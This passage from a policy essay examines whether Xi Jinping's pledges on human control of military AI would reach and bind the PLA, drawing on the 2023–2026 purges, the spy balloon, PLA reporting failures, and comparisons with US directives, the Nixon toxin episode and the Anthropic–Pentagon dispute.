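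Even so, the balloon is the strongest of these cases for thinking that the leader did not know. The claim came from intelligence agencies rather than from an impression formed in a meeting, and it is specific about what Xi knew and when. It could also be true even if he had approved the surveillance programme, so accepting it doesn't require believing that the PLA was spying against his wishes.

The PLA also failed to tell Xi about something more serious than a test date. If its operators were still tracking the balloon, they had days to report that it was heading for North America. Whether they hid the problem or hoped to fix it first, the stovepipe had survived Xi's reforms in at least one respect, since bad news from a unit did not reach him before foreigners discovered it.

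### Getting an answer within hours

If a PLA drone running on AI software fired on an American patrol aircraft, Washington would want to know within hours whether a person had ordered the attack, whether the software had malfunctioned and whether other drones might also fire. It could ask through the planned AI incident channel, but the answer would have to come from the PLA.

The satellite test suggests that an early Chinese denial might be sincere but wrong. Foreign ministry officials could deny knowing of an attack because nobody had told them about it. If American officials took this for a lie, they might conclude that Beijing had ordered the attack and was covering it up. They waited more than a week to find out in 2007, but they could hardly wait that long after an attack.

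Going straight to the leader can be faster. Hu confirmed the J-20's flight in the same meeting where Gates asked about it. But Hu only had to learn whether an aircraft had flown. To explain a drone attack, Xi would need the drone's data logs, its software settings and a record of what its operator had seen, and few people outside the unit and the manufacturer could interpret them. *China's Assertive Behavior—Part Four* (Swaine 2012) found that China's senior leaders often rely on the military for intelligence during crises.

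A conversation between the two presidents would not prove that the danger had passed, either. Chinese troops stayed at Chumar for days after Modi raised the standoff with Xi. In an AI incident, the Americans would need to see the remaining drones land or return to base, because a sincere promise from Xi would not protect American aircraft until his order reached every unit using the same software.

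The balloon is the most worrying precedent because the trouble began when it went off course, which the PLA had reason to keep quiet about. Military contacts did not help either, since the Pentagon said Beijing declined a call between the two defence chiefs immediately after the Americans shot the balloon down. If the PLA again waited to report a problem, Xi might first hear about it from Washington and have to choose between trusting an American account and defending a Chinese one he had not yet checked.

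Xi could reduce the delay by ordering units to report any AI malfunction near foreign forces to the CMC and the foreign ministry at the same time, before anyone has established the cause. No such order is publicly known. The order would not reduce the PLA's combat power, so it should be easier to impose than a limit on what the weapons may do. Officers would still have a reason to resist it, because they would have to report their own mistakes before they could fix them.

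## The purges of 2023 to 2026 and what Xi was told

In the three years after the balloon crossed the United States, Xi removed almost every general at the top of the PLA. No public evidence connects the purges with the balloon, but both raise doubts about how much his officers tell him. People who think his pledges bind the PLA can point to how easily he dismissed its commanders. Sceptics can reply that he had promoted most of those commanders himself and seems to have learned only years later what they were doing.

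### From the Rocket Force to the vice-chairmen

The purges started in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. In July 2023 Xi replaced its commander, Li Yuchao, with Wang Houbin, an outsider from the navy. By October investigators had moved on to Li's former deputy, Zhang Zhenzhong, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Purges* (2025).

Li Shangfu became defence minister in March 2023, disappeared from public view in August and lost the post in October. In June 2024 the Party expelled him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, a former commander of the Rocket Force. Both men have since received suspended death sentences for corruption (The Straits Times, *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026).

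Investigators then reached Miao Hua, who oversaw promotions and political loyalty as head of the CMC's political work department. The defence ministry announced in November 2024 that it had suspended him, according to California Insider's *China Ousts Another High-Ranking Military Leader as Purge Deepens*. The Party expelled him in October 2025 along with CMC vice-chairman He Weidong and seven other generals, including Wang Houbin. Seven of the nine had served in the Eastern Theatre Command, and the other two had worked directly under Miao, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Cronyism and Failed Promotions*.

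On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the CMC's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, according to the Associated Press' *China's top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026). Zhang's father had been a close friend of Xi's father, and Xi had kept Zhang on in 2022 when observers expected him to retire. Jonathan Czin, a former CIA analyst, said in Gulf Daily News' *Nobody is safe* that "truly nobody in the leadership is safe now".

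The German broadcaster DW pointed out that only one of the six generals sworn in as CMC members in March 2023 is still in office.

| General | Role on the CMC | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Lost his post in October 2023; the Party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024; the Party expelled him in October 2025 |
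| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Fell by March 2025; the Party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026; the Politburo expelled him in September |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; the Politburo expelled him in September |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Became vice-chairman in late 2025 and is still in office |

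Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count of the wider purge in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. They count only generals and lieutenant generals. By 24 February 2026, the authorities had officially purged 36 of these officers since 2022, and another 65 were missing or potentially purged, a total of 101.

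The figure of 65 is an estimate, because Lin and colleagues inferred most of the cases from officers' absence at meetings they should have attended. An absent general may be ill or may return. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theatre Command, went missing and then reappeared, though Xi later replaced him. In October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, named in the Chinese text of its communique. Some of the 16 were probably among the 65, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

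From 2020 onwards, Xi promoted 35 officers to the top rank of general or admiral. Investigators appear to have looked into 32 of them, and 29 have been purged or probably purged.

### Who is left on the CMC

The CMC now consists of Xi and Zhang Shengmin. Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, reported that the Central Committee gave Zhang a Politburo seat on 29 October, ending a period in which the PLA had no one there. The Committee announced no new CMC members, and none is publicly known to have joined since. On 6 December Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) still described Zhang as vice-chairman. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of the PLA, told The Straits Times that he didn't expect Xi to fill the empty seats before the Party congress in late 2027.

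Zhang Shengmin made his name as an investigator. He ran the military's discipline inspection commission during most of the purges, and in July 2026 Xi chose another veteran of that work, Zhang Shuguang, to lead it, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) notes that neither Xi nor Zhang Shengmin has commanded troops. If Xi asked the Central Military Commission whether an operator could realistically check a targeting program's choices in combat, nobody on it could answer from experience.

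Liu Zhenli's removal more immediately affects communication with foreign militaries. Western officials told Bloomberg that he had been the PLA's most effective contact for managing risk because he was more willing than others to keep communication channels open. The Institute for the Study of War expects Xi to handle more of this himself. That would leave foreign militaries with fewer people to call in a dispute over an AI weapon.

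Acting officers hold many posts below the CMC. Of 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined in February, 11 had a regular holder, 23 had an acting one and about 12 seemed to be empty. By August Xi had put new full generals in charge of some important commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

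### The missiles and the silo lids

The best-known evidence that the PLA hid its failings comes from American intelligence. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the assessments, that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and that silos in western China had lids that would not let missiles launch effectively. If that is true, somebody certified weapons that did not work, in the service whose readiness matters most to Xi.

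The American agencies have not published their evidence or said how many missiles and silos had these faults. The claim about water is the harder one to accept, because China's newer long-range missiles burn solid fuel, which nobody could replace with water. Crews normally fuel the older liquid-fuelled missiles only when preparing to launch. "Adding water" is also Chinese slang for padding or faking something, so an analyst may have taken a figure of speech literally.

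The silo story is more plausible, because the Pentagon's December 2024 report on the Chinese military also linked the Rocket Force investigations to fraud in building silos. The Pentagon judged that the Rocket Force had probably repaired the silos afterwards. Commercial satellite images first revealed the large western silo fields in 2021, so the PLA seems to have found the faults within a few years of construction, which means that somebody eventually checked the lids and reported the problem.

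Neither account establishes whom the fraud deceived. A contractor who delivered bad lids may have fooled the Rocket Force, which then passed on his assurances in good faith, or the force's commanders may have known and kept quiet. Xi would have received the same false picture in both cases, but his generals would have lied to him only in the second.

The longer history is more damaging. According to Lin and colleagues, the investigation of corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles, covers conduct as far back as the service's creation in 2015. Xi began removing its leaders in 2023, so officers were buying equipment corruptly for up to eight years while he either didn't know or didn't act.

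### What the PLA says about its own reports

The PLA has complained about false reporting for years. Its newspapers criticise exercises staged for show, with the result decided in advance, and use stock phrases for poor leadership. In War on the Rocks in 2019, the retired American officer Dennis Blasko described one of these phrases, the "five incapables". It refers to commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

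In March 2024 He Weidong, then a CMC vice-chairman, told military delegates to the legislature that the PLA had to crack down on "fake combat capabilities", the South China Morning Post reported. The Party expelled him nineteen months later. His expulsion suggests that an officer's public calls for honest reporting are a poor guide to whether Xi can trust him, though it doesn't prove that He Weidong had faked anything himself.

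These complaints count against the simplest version of the sceptics' case, in which Xi believes whatever his generals tell him. He has long known that units exaggerate. But unless he can check their reports independently, he may not know which ones are false, and suspecting every report may leave him no better informed than trusting them all.

Official statements are also inconsistent about how much remains to be done. The Central Committee declared in October that the leadership had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Weeks later, officials at the headquarters of several commands promised to root out lingering "toxic influences and entrenched problems", Lianhe Zaobao reported.

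### Trampling on the chairman responsibility system

On the day the investigations of Zhang and Liu became public, a *PLA Daily* editorial accused them of "seriously trampling on and harming" the chairman responsibility system, the rule that the CMC chairman has the final say. JURIST's *China defense ministry puts top general under investigation in anti-corruption push* (2026) said it was unclear which actions the editorial referred to. Most commentators took the phrase to mean that the two men had challenged Xi personally.

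Holly Snape, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, proposes a more institutional reading in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*. She shows that the system has become a large body of rules about who decides what and who must tell whom. According to a Chinese account of the CMC's internal work rules, the chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, the development of major weapons and important exchanges with foreign militaries. He must also sign every document issued in the CMC's name, and a vice-chairman needs his permission to leave Beijing on a troop inspection.

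A 2014 regulatory document added procedures meant to keep the chairman informed. Officers must ask for instructions on important matters and then report what they did. Their superiors check progress and order corrections, while information staff are supposed to gather news through more channels and verify it before passing it on. Breaking the rules is punishable, and in 2018 the CMC sent six inspection teams to check whether units were complying.

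On this reading, an officer could trample on the system without defying Xi directly. He might settle something that only the chairman may decide, or carry out an instruction and fail to report that it had gone badly. The rules would also suit an AI pledge, because Xi has to approve major weapons and so has a formal opportunity to ask how a person would stop an attack before the PLA builds the weapon. He may not use such opportunities, however. ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's New Military Position* observed that outsiders don't know how far the services clear their arms-buying plans with the CMC chairman.

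Snape doesn't claim to know what Zhang and Liu did. She thinks breaking these rules was probably not the main reason for their fall, because the Party chooses which rules to invoke when it explains a removal. She also argues that an almost empty CMC does not necessarily leave Xi unable to make or enforce decisions, because the reforms had already given him a direct line to the joint operations centre and the theatre commands have much of the expertise needed to carry out his orders. She concedes that the procedures for informing him may not work as intended.

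If the charge is true, it is a problem for anyone who relies on those procedures. Zhang and Liu sat at the top of the system and would have handled much of what reached the chairman. They would also have evaded that system until January 2026, even though Xi had spent thirteen years building it.

The formal findings came on 21 September. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators concluded that Zhang and Liu had formed self-serving cliques, taken huge bribes in return for promotions, and been "disloyal and dishonest to the Party". The last phrase is a stock formula in Party discipline cases, and officials often use it for people who lie to investigators or conceal their private affairs. It doesn't by itself show that the two misled Xi about the army, and the published findings don't mention a false report about weapons, training or readiness.

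The accusations also changed. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that in January official sources did not directly accuse the two men of taking bribes, although they usually do in such cases. By September, bribery was prominent among the accusations. Investigators may have discovered it later, or the leadership may have wanted a more familiar crime to put before military prosecutors.

A different account of Zhang's fall would suggest the opposite lesson. The Institute for the Study of War cites an analyst who thinks Zhang may have disagreed with Xi's goal of being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, because he judged that the PLA needed more time. In that case, Zhang was bringing Xi bad news, and other officers may conclude that this caused his fall. No public evidence confirms this account, but it can influence officers even if it is wrong.

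### The fall of Zhong Shaojun

To reduce his dependence on generals, Xi sent his civilian aide Zhong Shaojun to the CMC General Office, which handles the chairman's documents, in 2013 and later made him its director. A book from the US National Defense University's press described Zhong as Xi's most important "eyes and ears" in the PLA, according to a Taiwanese summary of an August 2026 Washington Post article.

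Zhong left the General Office in 2024. According to the dissident news site Aboluowang, outsiders learned of his new job as political commissar of China's National Defence University only in August 2025, when Singapore's defence ministry posted a photograph of him meeting one of its officials. Someone else replaced him that October. In January 2026 a commentator with a record of accurate tips about arrests reported that Xi had purged him, but Chinese officials said nothing for months.

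On 28 August 2026 the legislature announced that the General Office's assembly of servicemen had removed Zhong and Zhang Youxia as deputies to the National People's Congress. The removal was a formality, because that assembly had chosen them as deputies, but it showed that Zhong was in serious trouble. On 29 October the Central Committee confirmed his expulsion from the Party, along with Zhang's and Liu's.

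The list also includes Fang Yongxiang, who seems to have taken over from Zhong. Observers guessed that Fang was the new director because he accompanied Xi on a visit to an army medical university in April 2024, according to Aboluowang. *Zhong Shaojun*, an online encyclopedia entry, names him as Zhong's successor in the office that serves the chairman directly. Neither source is strong, and Chinese officials have not published Fang's career in detail. If the sources are right, Xi has expelled two successive heads of the office that was supposed to keep him informed.

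It is unclear what Zhong did wrong. The communique accuses him only of serious violations of discipline and law, without saying whether they happened at the General Office or at the university. Dennis Wilder, another former CIA analyst, called Zhong's removal surprising but thought it fitted Xi's recent willingness to purge apparently loyal subordinates. Wilder also thought investigators were working through the purged generals' networks.

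If Zhong sold access or filtered reports while he ran the General Office, Xi would have reason to doubt years of information he received through it. If Zhong was only close to the wrong people, the reports may have been sound, but Xi has lost one of the few senior officers who did not owe his career to the army. Either explanation weakens the case for relying on the office to tell Xi whether units are keeping a promise about AI.

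The inspectors are another possible source of information for Xi, since their reports don't pass through the commanders they examine. They have survived the purges better than most, and one of them is now the CMC's only general. But according to Lin and colleagues, two leaders of the discipline inspection commission have been purged or probably purged since 2022.

### What the purges say about enforcing a pledge

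The purges are strong evidence of Xi's power over people. He purged retired officers, commanders he had promoted and a general whose family had been close to his own, and no known mutiny or public protest followed. A US president can dismiss generals, but could hardly use the party he leads to imprison dozens of them. Any Chinese officer who knew that Xi cared about human control of AI, and expected to be caught breaking a rule that required it, would have strong reason to obey.

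Lin and colleagues found that the bureaucracy could still issue instructions, pass them down and carry them out, and that the PLA's overall activity around Taiwan and Japan and in the South China Sea increased in 2025. The November 2026 lecture campaign on Party discipline shows how quickly the leadership can spread a message, even with so many posts empty. Lianhe Zaobao reported that the campaign's 37 lectures and 41 discussion sessions reached more than 101,000 people directly.

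More complicated work shows signs of strain. China took 19 days to start a large exercise around Taiwan in April 2025, compared with three or four days for each of two exercises the year before, and it held six exercises with Russia instead of 14. Lin and colleagues think the purges probably contributed to both. They also doubt that acting commanders have the authority or experience to make larger changes in what the PLA does. Building human control into many kinds of weapon would be such a change, so the purges may delay an order to do so even if nobody resists it.

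The bigger weakness of the enforcement argument is that Xi can only punish what he discovers. The clearest example is Li Shangfu, whom Xi let become defence minister in March 2023 and removed that October. It would have been strange to appoint a man he was about to purge, so Xi probably learned something important in between. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to He Weidong, whom Xi promoted unusually fast.

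Another possible explanation for many of these cases is that Xi knew most generals were corrupt, tolerated it while they were useful, and acted when he began to distrust them or their patrons. The close connections among the nine generals expelled in October 2025 fit this explanation, as does Wilder's view that investigators are now pursuing Zhang Youxia's network. If so, Xi was less ignorant than the sceptics claim. But officers watching these cases would learn to choose their patrons carefully, which would not make them more likely to honour an AI pledge.

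Fear may now keep bad news from Xi, but this is less certain. The Institute for the Study of War predicts that officers will be less willing to challenge him and that he may surround himself with sycophants. That is plausible, but nobody has documented a case since the purges. Fear could also lead officers to report faults early, since that may be safest when investigators seem likely to find the fault anyway, particularly if a rival might report it first.

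China recently encouraged that sort of informing with a new call for tips about military procurement, according to a headline carried with The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Tips let people bypass a corrupt superior, although a leadership that could rely on ordinary reports would need them less. They are also more likely to expose theft than careless use of AI, because an engineer who resents a colleague's bribes may see nothing wrong with using AI to make a weapon faster.

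Wuthnow argues in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* that Xi also largely preserved the PLA's traditional autonomy from the Party leadership, partly to persuade it to accept his reforms. The purges replaced the people who had that autonomy, but there is no sign that civilians have since gained a larger role in checking weapons or training.

On balance, the purges make it more likely that an explicit order from Xi on AI would reach the PLA, but they don't show that he would learn if units ignored it. The corruption he punished was illegal, left financial evidence and had many victims, yet some of it went on for years. Rushing an operator's decision may break no written rule and may help the unit pass its tests.

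### Evidence that would settle the question

The trials of Zhang and Liu could help show whether Xi's generals misled him. Military courts are likely to hear the cases in secret, but the official summaries will probably name the offences. A conviction for falsifying readiness reports would be much better evidence of deception than another conviction for bribery. It would also warn other officers that concealment is itself a crime.

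Promotions may reveal more. If a commander reported that a new drone had failed its tests, lost a year on the programme and still received a better post, other officers would see that Xi tolerates bad news. They will conclude that he doesn't if only officers who claim to have met every target are promoted. The PLA's centenary in August 2027 offers a test, because it would be surprising if an army that had lost so many of its leaders had no delays to report.

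The dates of the misconduct in future cases will also help show how quickly Xi learns of it. Investigators have been uncovering corruption that began as long ago as 2015. If the next cases concern misconduct from 2025 or 2026, Xi is finding out sooner, and fear of his inspectors is more likely to change what units do. If the cases keep reaching back a decade, he is still finding out long after the event.

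An accident, such as a stray balloon or malfunctioning drone, would be the best test. Foreign governments could see whether China's foreign ministry had an accurate account within a day and whether the PLA later punished anyone. Punishing the crew for the accident would teach other units to hide theirs. If the PLA instead punished a commander for concealing it and spared the crew who reported it, that would be the best sign yet that Xi could learn about a breach of his AI pledge from his own officers.

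## The comparison: how a US president's commitment reaches the Pentagon

The Constitution makes the US president commander in chief, so he can order the military to keep a promise of restraint without a vote in Congress. The assumption behind the case for Xi's dual role, that a US president's promise reaches the armed forces less directly, is therefore mostly wrong for promises of this kind. But the president can't make his order outlast his presidency, and he can't stop Congress, judges and reporters from asking whether the Pentagon is following it.

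### The American rule on nuclear weapons

When Biden agreed with Xi in Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, the Pentagon already had a stricter rule. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a public statement of nuclear policy, committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The rule is stricter than the Lima sentence because it also covers actions "informing" the decision, a word that also appears in the Seoul blueprint.

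In October 2024, three weeks before Lima, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI known as NSM-25. The White House released its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) with it. According to Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework regulated three categories of AI use: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and those affecting federal personnel. The prohibited uses included taking the human out of the nuclear loop, which SecurityWeek summarised as a ban on any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. The framework was a public instruction from the leader's office to the agencies that would have to obey, and nobody has found a document of that kind in China. However, the Lima pledge can't have caused the framework, because the framework came first.

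Congress added its own version that December in the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy law. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the policy that Biden and Xi had backed, though Congress had been working on the act for months. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This is weaker than the framework because it covers carrying out the president's decision but not informing it, and the same section supports AI in early warning networks. It also creates no penalty and requires no inspection.

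On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and its nuclear prohibition. Trump's memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons, so he seems to have removed the rule along with everything else rather than rejected it specifically. It does require all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor a system and take corrective action. Trump also promised a classified annex within 90 days. If the annex contains a new nuclear rule, outsiders can't see it, just as they can't see any orders the CMC may have given.

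| Document | Rule on nuclear use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Biden's policy; it does not bind Trump |
| 2024 framework | No AI use may remove that human | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | AI should not compromise human action in carrying out the president's decisions | In force |
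| Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Not law |

The measure in the last row could restore some of what Trump removed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a categorical ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's version had not moved past the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

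The strictest American prohibition lasted nineteen months, and the rule still in force as law is the weakest that Washington adopted. None of this suggests that Washington plans to automate a launch.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon order, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

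That phrase doesn't mean that a person approves every attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Yet in June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* carried a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy, and that only the lowest, "semi-autonomous", roughly matches that description. The Pentagon therefore promised more than the directive requires. Bessent described a looser promise, that a human would be "involved", which would fit the directive as written.

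The directive is stronger on procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

Congress has gradually made this process more visible. As Basumallik and colleagues describe, it first required the Pentagon to brief its defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. A year later it required annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon has also had to send the committees an unclassified written notice within 30 days of any waiver, explaining the reasons for it and describing the weapon. Nobody outside the PLA is known to receive anything similar about Chinese weapons.

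These laws require the Pentagon to report on its rule but allow it to change the rule. In his June memorandum Trump ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due in early September, but the 2023 version is still the latest publicly known. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. Gallego (2026) also warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American use of their bases or airspace. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

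Experts disagree about whether Trump is loosening or tightening limits on AI. The privacy group EPIC takes the first view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious approach after Trump initially left AI companies fairly free to act as they chose. The new directive, if it becomes public, will be better evidence of his direction than the memorandum.

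The Senate committee's draft would take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. According to Liang, it would require weapons to have a way for an operator to intervene or stop them, and to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators could then check whether a person had made a decision. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon and gives it a year to update its policy.

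### What slows a president down

American officers also receive competing messages. In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A programme manager who delays a drone to give its operator more time faces the same conflict as the Chinese officer who has been told to build intelligent weapons by 2027.

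Where a president needs new money or organisations, Congress and the armed services can delay him. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should start operating by October 2027 and that such a command needs authorisation from Congress. The Pentagon does have a way round Congress, because according to the memo Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. The army, navy and air force also have budgets and careers that depend on the programmes they run now. By contrast, Xi's reorganisation of the PLA's top commands in early 2016 took only weeks.

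The memo is dated 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting. As Vincent describes it, it covers careers in robotics, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but includes no instruction on keeping humans involved. Trump may still have sent one, but the public evidence for a new American order after Shenzhen is no stronger than for a Chinese one.

Buying rules add further delay, because a promise about how a weapon behaves has to be written into its specifications and contracts before a company builds it. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the method isn't due until June 2027 and major systems don't have to be assessed until January 2028. By then companies will have replaced today's models several times. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major, so a targeting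 model used by a small team could be exempt.

All this delays a pledge of restraint less than one that requires building something. A president who wants the military to stop doing something needs no new command or extra money, so Xi's speed advantage is smallest for the simplest pledges. It is larger for pledges that require redesigned weapons and realistic tests. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congress would have to overrule the executive here for a commitment to human control to have practical effect.

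### Who would notice a breach

Vincent published the details of the internal memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command two days after it was issued. A comparable CMC document might stay secret for decades. A leak like this is the quickest way for Congress or a foreign government to learn what the Pentagon has told its own people.

Official investigators are slower but have better access. The Pentagon's inspector general examines the department from inside and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. The Government Accountability Office audits it from outside on behalf of Congress, so a president can't simply tell it to stop. Inspectors general are less secure, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

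Courts can force the government to explain its actions only if someone with a legal grievance sues. A broken promise to Xi would give nobody such a grievance, and Trump's June memorandum states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

The bodies that can obstruct a president can also make his promise more reliable. If a rule needed a vote in Congress, the president might wait years for it or get a weaker one. But once Congress had passed it, neither he nor his successor could cancel it alone, and the committees that delayed it would have a stake in whether the Pentagon complied. Section 1638 is a modest example, since it survived the change of president while Biden's framework did not.

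### Nixon and the shellfish toxin

The most instructive American failure followed a clear presidential order. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and told the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. It was unclear whether this covered toxins, which are chemical poisons produced by living things, and on 14 February 1970 he renounced those too. Over the next few years the army destroyed its biological weapons, giving up a real military capability on the president's word, without a vote in Congress.

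The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept some of its toxin supply. For years an army unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland had developed and stored poisons for the agency. The Senate committee under Frank Church found in its 1976 final report that a CIA scientist had acquired about 11 grams of shellfish toxin from the army staff there, despite instructions to give up the material. He put the toxin, which was enough to kill thousands of people, in a little-used agency laboratory.

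Richard Helms, the CIA director at the time, testified that he had told his subordinates to get rid of the poisons, but he gave the instruction orally. Nathan Gordon, the chemist who kept the toxin, told the senators he had not thought Nixon's order covered the agency's supply. Extracting the toxin from shellfish was also very laborious, so a specialist had an obvious reason to want to save it. Nobody outside Gordon's small group checked what had happened to it.

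The toxin stayed there for five years. At the end of 1974, newspaper reports of illegal spying on Americans led Congress and President Gerald Ford to open investigations of the CIA. The agency searched its own files and storerooms and found the toxin in 1975. William Colby, its director by then, reported the discovery, and that September the Church committee questioned him, Helms and Gordon in public.

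Nixon had resigned by then, and there is no evidence that he had known. He had commanded the army and supervised the CIA throughout, so everyone involved answered to the person who gave the order. The order failed because of an ambiguous category, an oral instruction and a specialist who thought he had a good reason. The same three problems could defeat an order from Xi about AI. Compared with a can of poison, a model that ranks targets is also much easier to copy and to describe as something else.

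The CIA found the toxin itself, after reporters and senators had made it more afraid of hiding its secrets than of disclosing them. No auditor had been looking for it. Xi's inspectors can frighten PLA officers at least as much, but an officer who finds something embarrassing has no independent committee to take it to.

In the same years, the Senate first delayed a president's pledge and then helped make it last. In 1970 Nixon asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons. Senators held it up in a dispute over tear gas and herbicides until December 1974, four months after he had left office. They then approved it together with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping biological weapons. Other governments had waited more than four years, but the commitment now bound Nixon's successors too.

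### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over limits on military AI reached the American courts. In January Hegseth instructed the department to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work.

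The Pentagon made the two designations under different laws, and two courts reached different results on them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

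The government's worry is serious, because a commander can't depend on software that its maker might restrict during a war. Trump made this worry into general policy in June with a memorandum directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable, or prevent the use of, an AI system that American forces rely on. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy.

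But these measures also weaken a check on the Pentagon. A supplier that refuses to let its model run a fully autonomous weapon is enforcing a form of human control, whatever its motives. If Trump did promise Xi that humans would take part in military decisions, Anthropic's condition would have helped him keep the promise, but his own government had spent most of the year fighting that condition.

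The case is weaker evidence about obedience inside the armed forces, because Hegseth was carrying out the president's policy and the resistance came from a contractor. The rulings also did not settle how much control a person must have over a weapon. Still, anyone in Beijing could learn from the case which limits the Pentagon had refused and how it justified refusing them. No Chinese company is known to have taken the PLA to court over the use of its AI, so Washington has no comparable way to learn what the PLA asks of its suppliers.

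### How the two systems differ

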